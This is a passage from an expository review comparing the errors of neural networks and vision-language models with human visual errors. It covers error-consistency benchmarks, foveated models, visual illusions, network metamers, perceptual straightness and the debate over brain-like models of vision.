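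The result raises a problem for the usual way of building biologically inspired networks, in which researchers train the back-end on the output of the front-end. The back-end can then learn to compensate for whatever the front-end removes. Wolff and colleagues report that the networks Jang and Tong trained on blurred pictures had slightly higher error consistency than standard ones but stayed well below 0.2. Training with blur may teach a network to recognize pictures that an observer who can't see fine detail would get wrong. The comparison is loose, because Jang and Tong's networks were also smaller and had far less training data. Still, it is a reason to test a VOneBlock or a foveated sensor with as little retraining as possible.

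Scale alone no longer makes networks' mistakes more like people's on this benchmark. OpenCLIP had about five times as much training data as the CLIP network from 2021 and was 7 points more accurate, but both had a kappa of 0.28. A vision transformer with 22 billion parameters reached 80% accuracy and a kappa of 0.26. On the artificial distortions of LAION-C, Li and colleagues found kappas between 0.15 and 0.45 for networks trained on web-scale data.

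### Central and peripheral pathways

In 2017, Panqu Wang and Garrison Cottrell compared a model with peripheral vision to human data from an experiment by Adam Larson and Lester Loschky. Larson and Loschky had shown people either the central disc of a scene or only the area around it. People recognised scenes better from the periphery, although the centre was more useful for its size. Networks trained on scenes reproduced both results. When Wang and Cottrell gave one network separate central and peripheral pathways, it learned to rely more on the peripheral one.

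This match is real but easy to achieve, because it covers only average accuracy in a few viewing conditions. Two observers with the same averages can fail on entirely different scenes. The peripheral advantage may also come from the photographs, since the surroundings are often enough for any observer to identify a scene. By contrast, Deza and Konkle's foveated networks favoured the centre when the centre and surround showed different scenes.

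### Vision-language models

Vision-language models answer written questions about pictures, so researchers can compare them with people on many more tasks than naming objects. Their errors have matched people's more closely on some tests than on others.

*Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) found that, on six chart-reading tests, every model's pattern of errors matched the human pattern much less closely than two halves of the human data matched each other. By August 2026, *More Accurate, Less Human* reported much closer agreement on Gestalt grouping, the tendency to see separate elements as belonging together. The strongest models' agreement with a panel of ten people, measured by kappa, was 0.54 to 0.59, while pairs of people averaged 0.49. The panel's most typical member had a kappa of 0.62 with the other nine, so these models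 were within the human range.

On general questions about pictures, the strongest models no longer make many more mistakes than people. In *HumanVQA*, from November 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash missed 28 questions that most participants answered correctly. Participants missed 32 to 71 questions that a model answered correctly, depending on the model.

About three-quarters of these human misses came from three sets of questions, one of which, V\*, asks about small details in large pictures. A person with one fovea may not find such a detail, whereas a model can process the whole picture at once. A foveated network with a limited number of glimpses might miss the same questions, which would make V\* a useful test for it. But participants also disagreed more on the questions they missed, so some of those questions may be ambiguous or have a wrong official answer.

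The models tended to fail on different questions. For 518 of the questions, at least 85% of participants answered correctly, and all eleven strong models solved about half of those. There were only two that nine or more models got wrong. Convolutional networks in 2020 had failed on largely the same pictures as one another, so today's models seem less alike on questions that people find easy. But models still share some weaknesses. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models failed on the same 16% of questions in all three attempts, and on 62% of the counting questions.

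Visual illusions test models differently, because a model that sees as people do should make the same errors. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) recreated ten types of illusion for which 256 people had given quick answers. The leading models were rarely fooled. When asked how often people would be fooled, they predicted fairly well which pictures would mislead people, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.76. But their own answers correlated with people's errors at only 0.10 to 0.30. The models seem to have learned about the illusions from text, without having a similar perceptual response.

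In the Müller-Lyer illusion, fins at the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter. The average size of the illusion in one open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, matched the average in people almost perfectly. But only outward fins misled the model, while both outward and inward fins mislead people, so a matching average doesn't show that the individual errors match.

Several recent tests focus on mistakes that people would rarely make. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they averaged 86% when they had to answer correctly on repeated tries and on closely related versions of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning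 helped much less there than on text.

That 73% doesn't measure the share of perceptual errors in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues wrote the starting questions to be easy for people and kept only those that at least one of five models had failed in four tries. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which used different questions and classified errors differently, attributed 53% of 8,573 failures to perception and 41% to inferring what a picture implies. Both tests suggest that perception is still a major weakness of models that reason well, but neither figure measures whether people and models fail on the same items.

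### What networks treat as the same

A network and a person can give the same answers but ignore different information in an image. Network metamers, which are images generated to produce nearly the same responses in a network as a natural image does, reveal these differences. If a network ignored only what people ignore, people would recognise the objects in its metamers.

Jenelle Feather and colleagues found that people often could not recognise anything in metamers made from a network's late layers. This held for networks trained with and without labels, and for networks that process sound. Adversarial training and other changes made the metamers easier to recognise but did not remove the difference between people and networks. Other networks usually failed to recognise the metamers that people could not recognise, so some of what each network ignores seems to be specific to that network.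 Neither a network's robustness nor its score on brain benchmarks fully predicted how recognisable its metamers were.

Perceptual straightness tests how a representation changes over time. Olivier Hénaff and colleagues had found that when people watch a natural video, their perception follows a straighter path than the pixel values do. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* applied their measure to networks. If x_t is a layer's response to frame t, the change from the previous frame is v_t = x_t − x_{t−1}, and the curvature at that frame is the angle between two successive changes:

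c_t = arccos[(v_t · v_{t+1}) / (|v_t| |v_{t+1}|)]

Three frames at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) lie on a straight path, so the angle is 0 degrees. If the third frame is at (1, 1) instead, the angle is 90 degrees. The curvature of a video is the average of these angles over its frames.

Ordinarily trained object-recognition networks made the path more curved than it was in the pixels, while most adversarially trained ones made it straighter. The VOneNet's V1 stage straightened the path, but its later layers undid this. Removing the model's added noise made the path less curved, but it still bent after the V1 stage. A human-like first stage therefore did not lead the rest of the network to develop a human-like representation.

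Something specific to adversarial training seems to straighten the path. Robustness to attack does not explain the difference, because VOneNets are also more robust than ordinary networks but did not straighten it. Neither did networks built to resist common corruptions. The result is odd because adversarial training has no known counterpart in the brain, but it fits the earlier finding by Dapello and colleagues that adversarial training and VOneNets produce robustness through different mechanisms.

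Straightness also depends on the task. Adversarially trained networks that label every pixel did not straighten the path, presumably because their output has to change whenever something moves. A straight path has a practical benefit for object recognition, where an adversarially trained ResNet-50 changed its predictions less from frame to frame. But straightness is weak evidence that a model makes human-like errors, since adversarially trained ResNet-50s still had a kappa of at most 0.24 with people.

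### Does resemblance to the brain lead to human-like behaviour?

The strongest evidence that imitating the brain can make a network's mistakes more like people's comes from later stages of the visual system than V1. In 2023, Joel Dapello, Kohitij Kar and colleagues recorded from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area near the end of the object-recognition pathway, and trained networks both to name objects and to match the recordings. The networks that matched the recordings more closely also made errors more like people's and resisted adversarial attacks better. These benefits did not extend to kinds of object missing from the recordings.

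Human brain scans point to the same part of the visual system. Shao and colleagues analysed networks matched to brain scans and found that matching higher visual areas improved robustness more than matching V1. Those experiments measured robustness, not agreement with people's errors, but they suggest that V1 alone may be the wrong stage to copy.

In 2022, Chong Guo and colleagues computed perturbations designed to change the responses of individual neurons in the macaque visual system. The neurons were about as sensitive as the units of adversarially trained networks. If single neurons are this sensitive, matching model units to them one by one cannot by itself explain or reproduce the robustness of human vision. The brain may gain stability by combining many neurons, or people may be less robust to attacks tailored to their own visual system than experiments with attacks designed for networks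 suggest.

In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2022), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued more broadly that a network can predict brain activity or human errors on a benchmark without working as the visual system does. For example, shape and texture usually go together in photographs, so a network that uses only texture may still predict the responses of cells that respond to shape. They want researchers to test models with experiments that vary one property at a time, as psychologists do, and they argue that neural networks explain almost none of the findings from such experiments. CORnet-S is an example of the problem they describe, with a high Brain-Score but a kappa of 0.066.

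The published replies accept much of the evidence but draw different conclusions. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) argues that the remedy lies in training data and learning algorithms, which fits the large effect of training images on error consistency. Tal Golan and colleagues answered that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses about vision rather than a single hypothesis. On that view, the failure of CORnet-S counts against its design and training, and researchers should build and test other networks. The two sides disagree less about which experiments to run than about how much credit to give a network that predicts brain activity but has not yet passed them.
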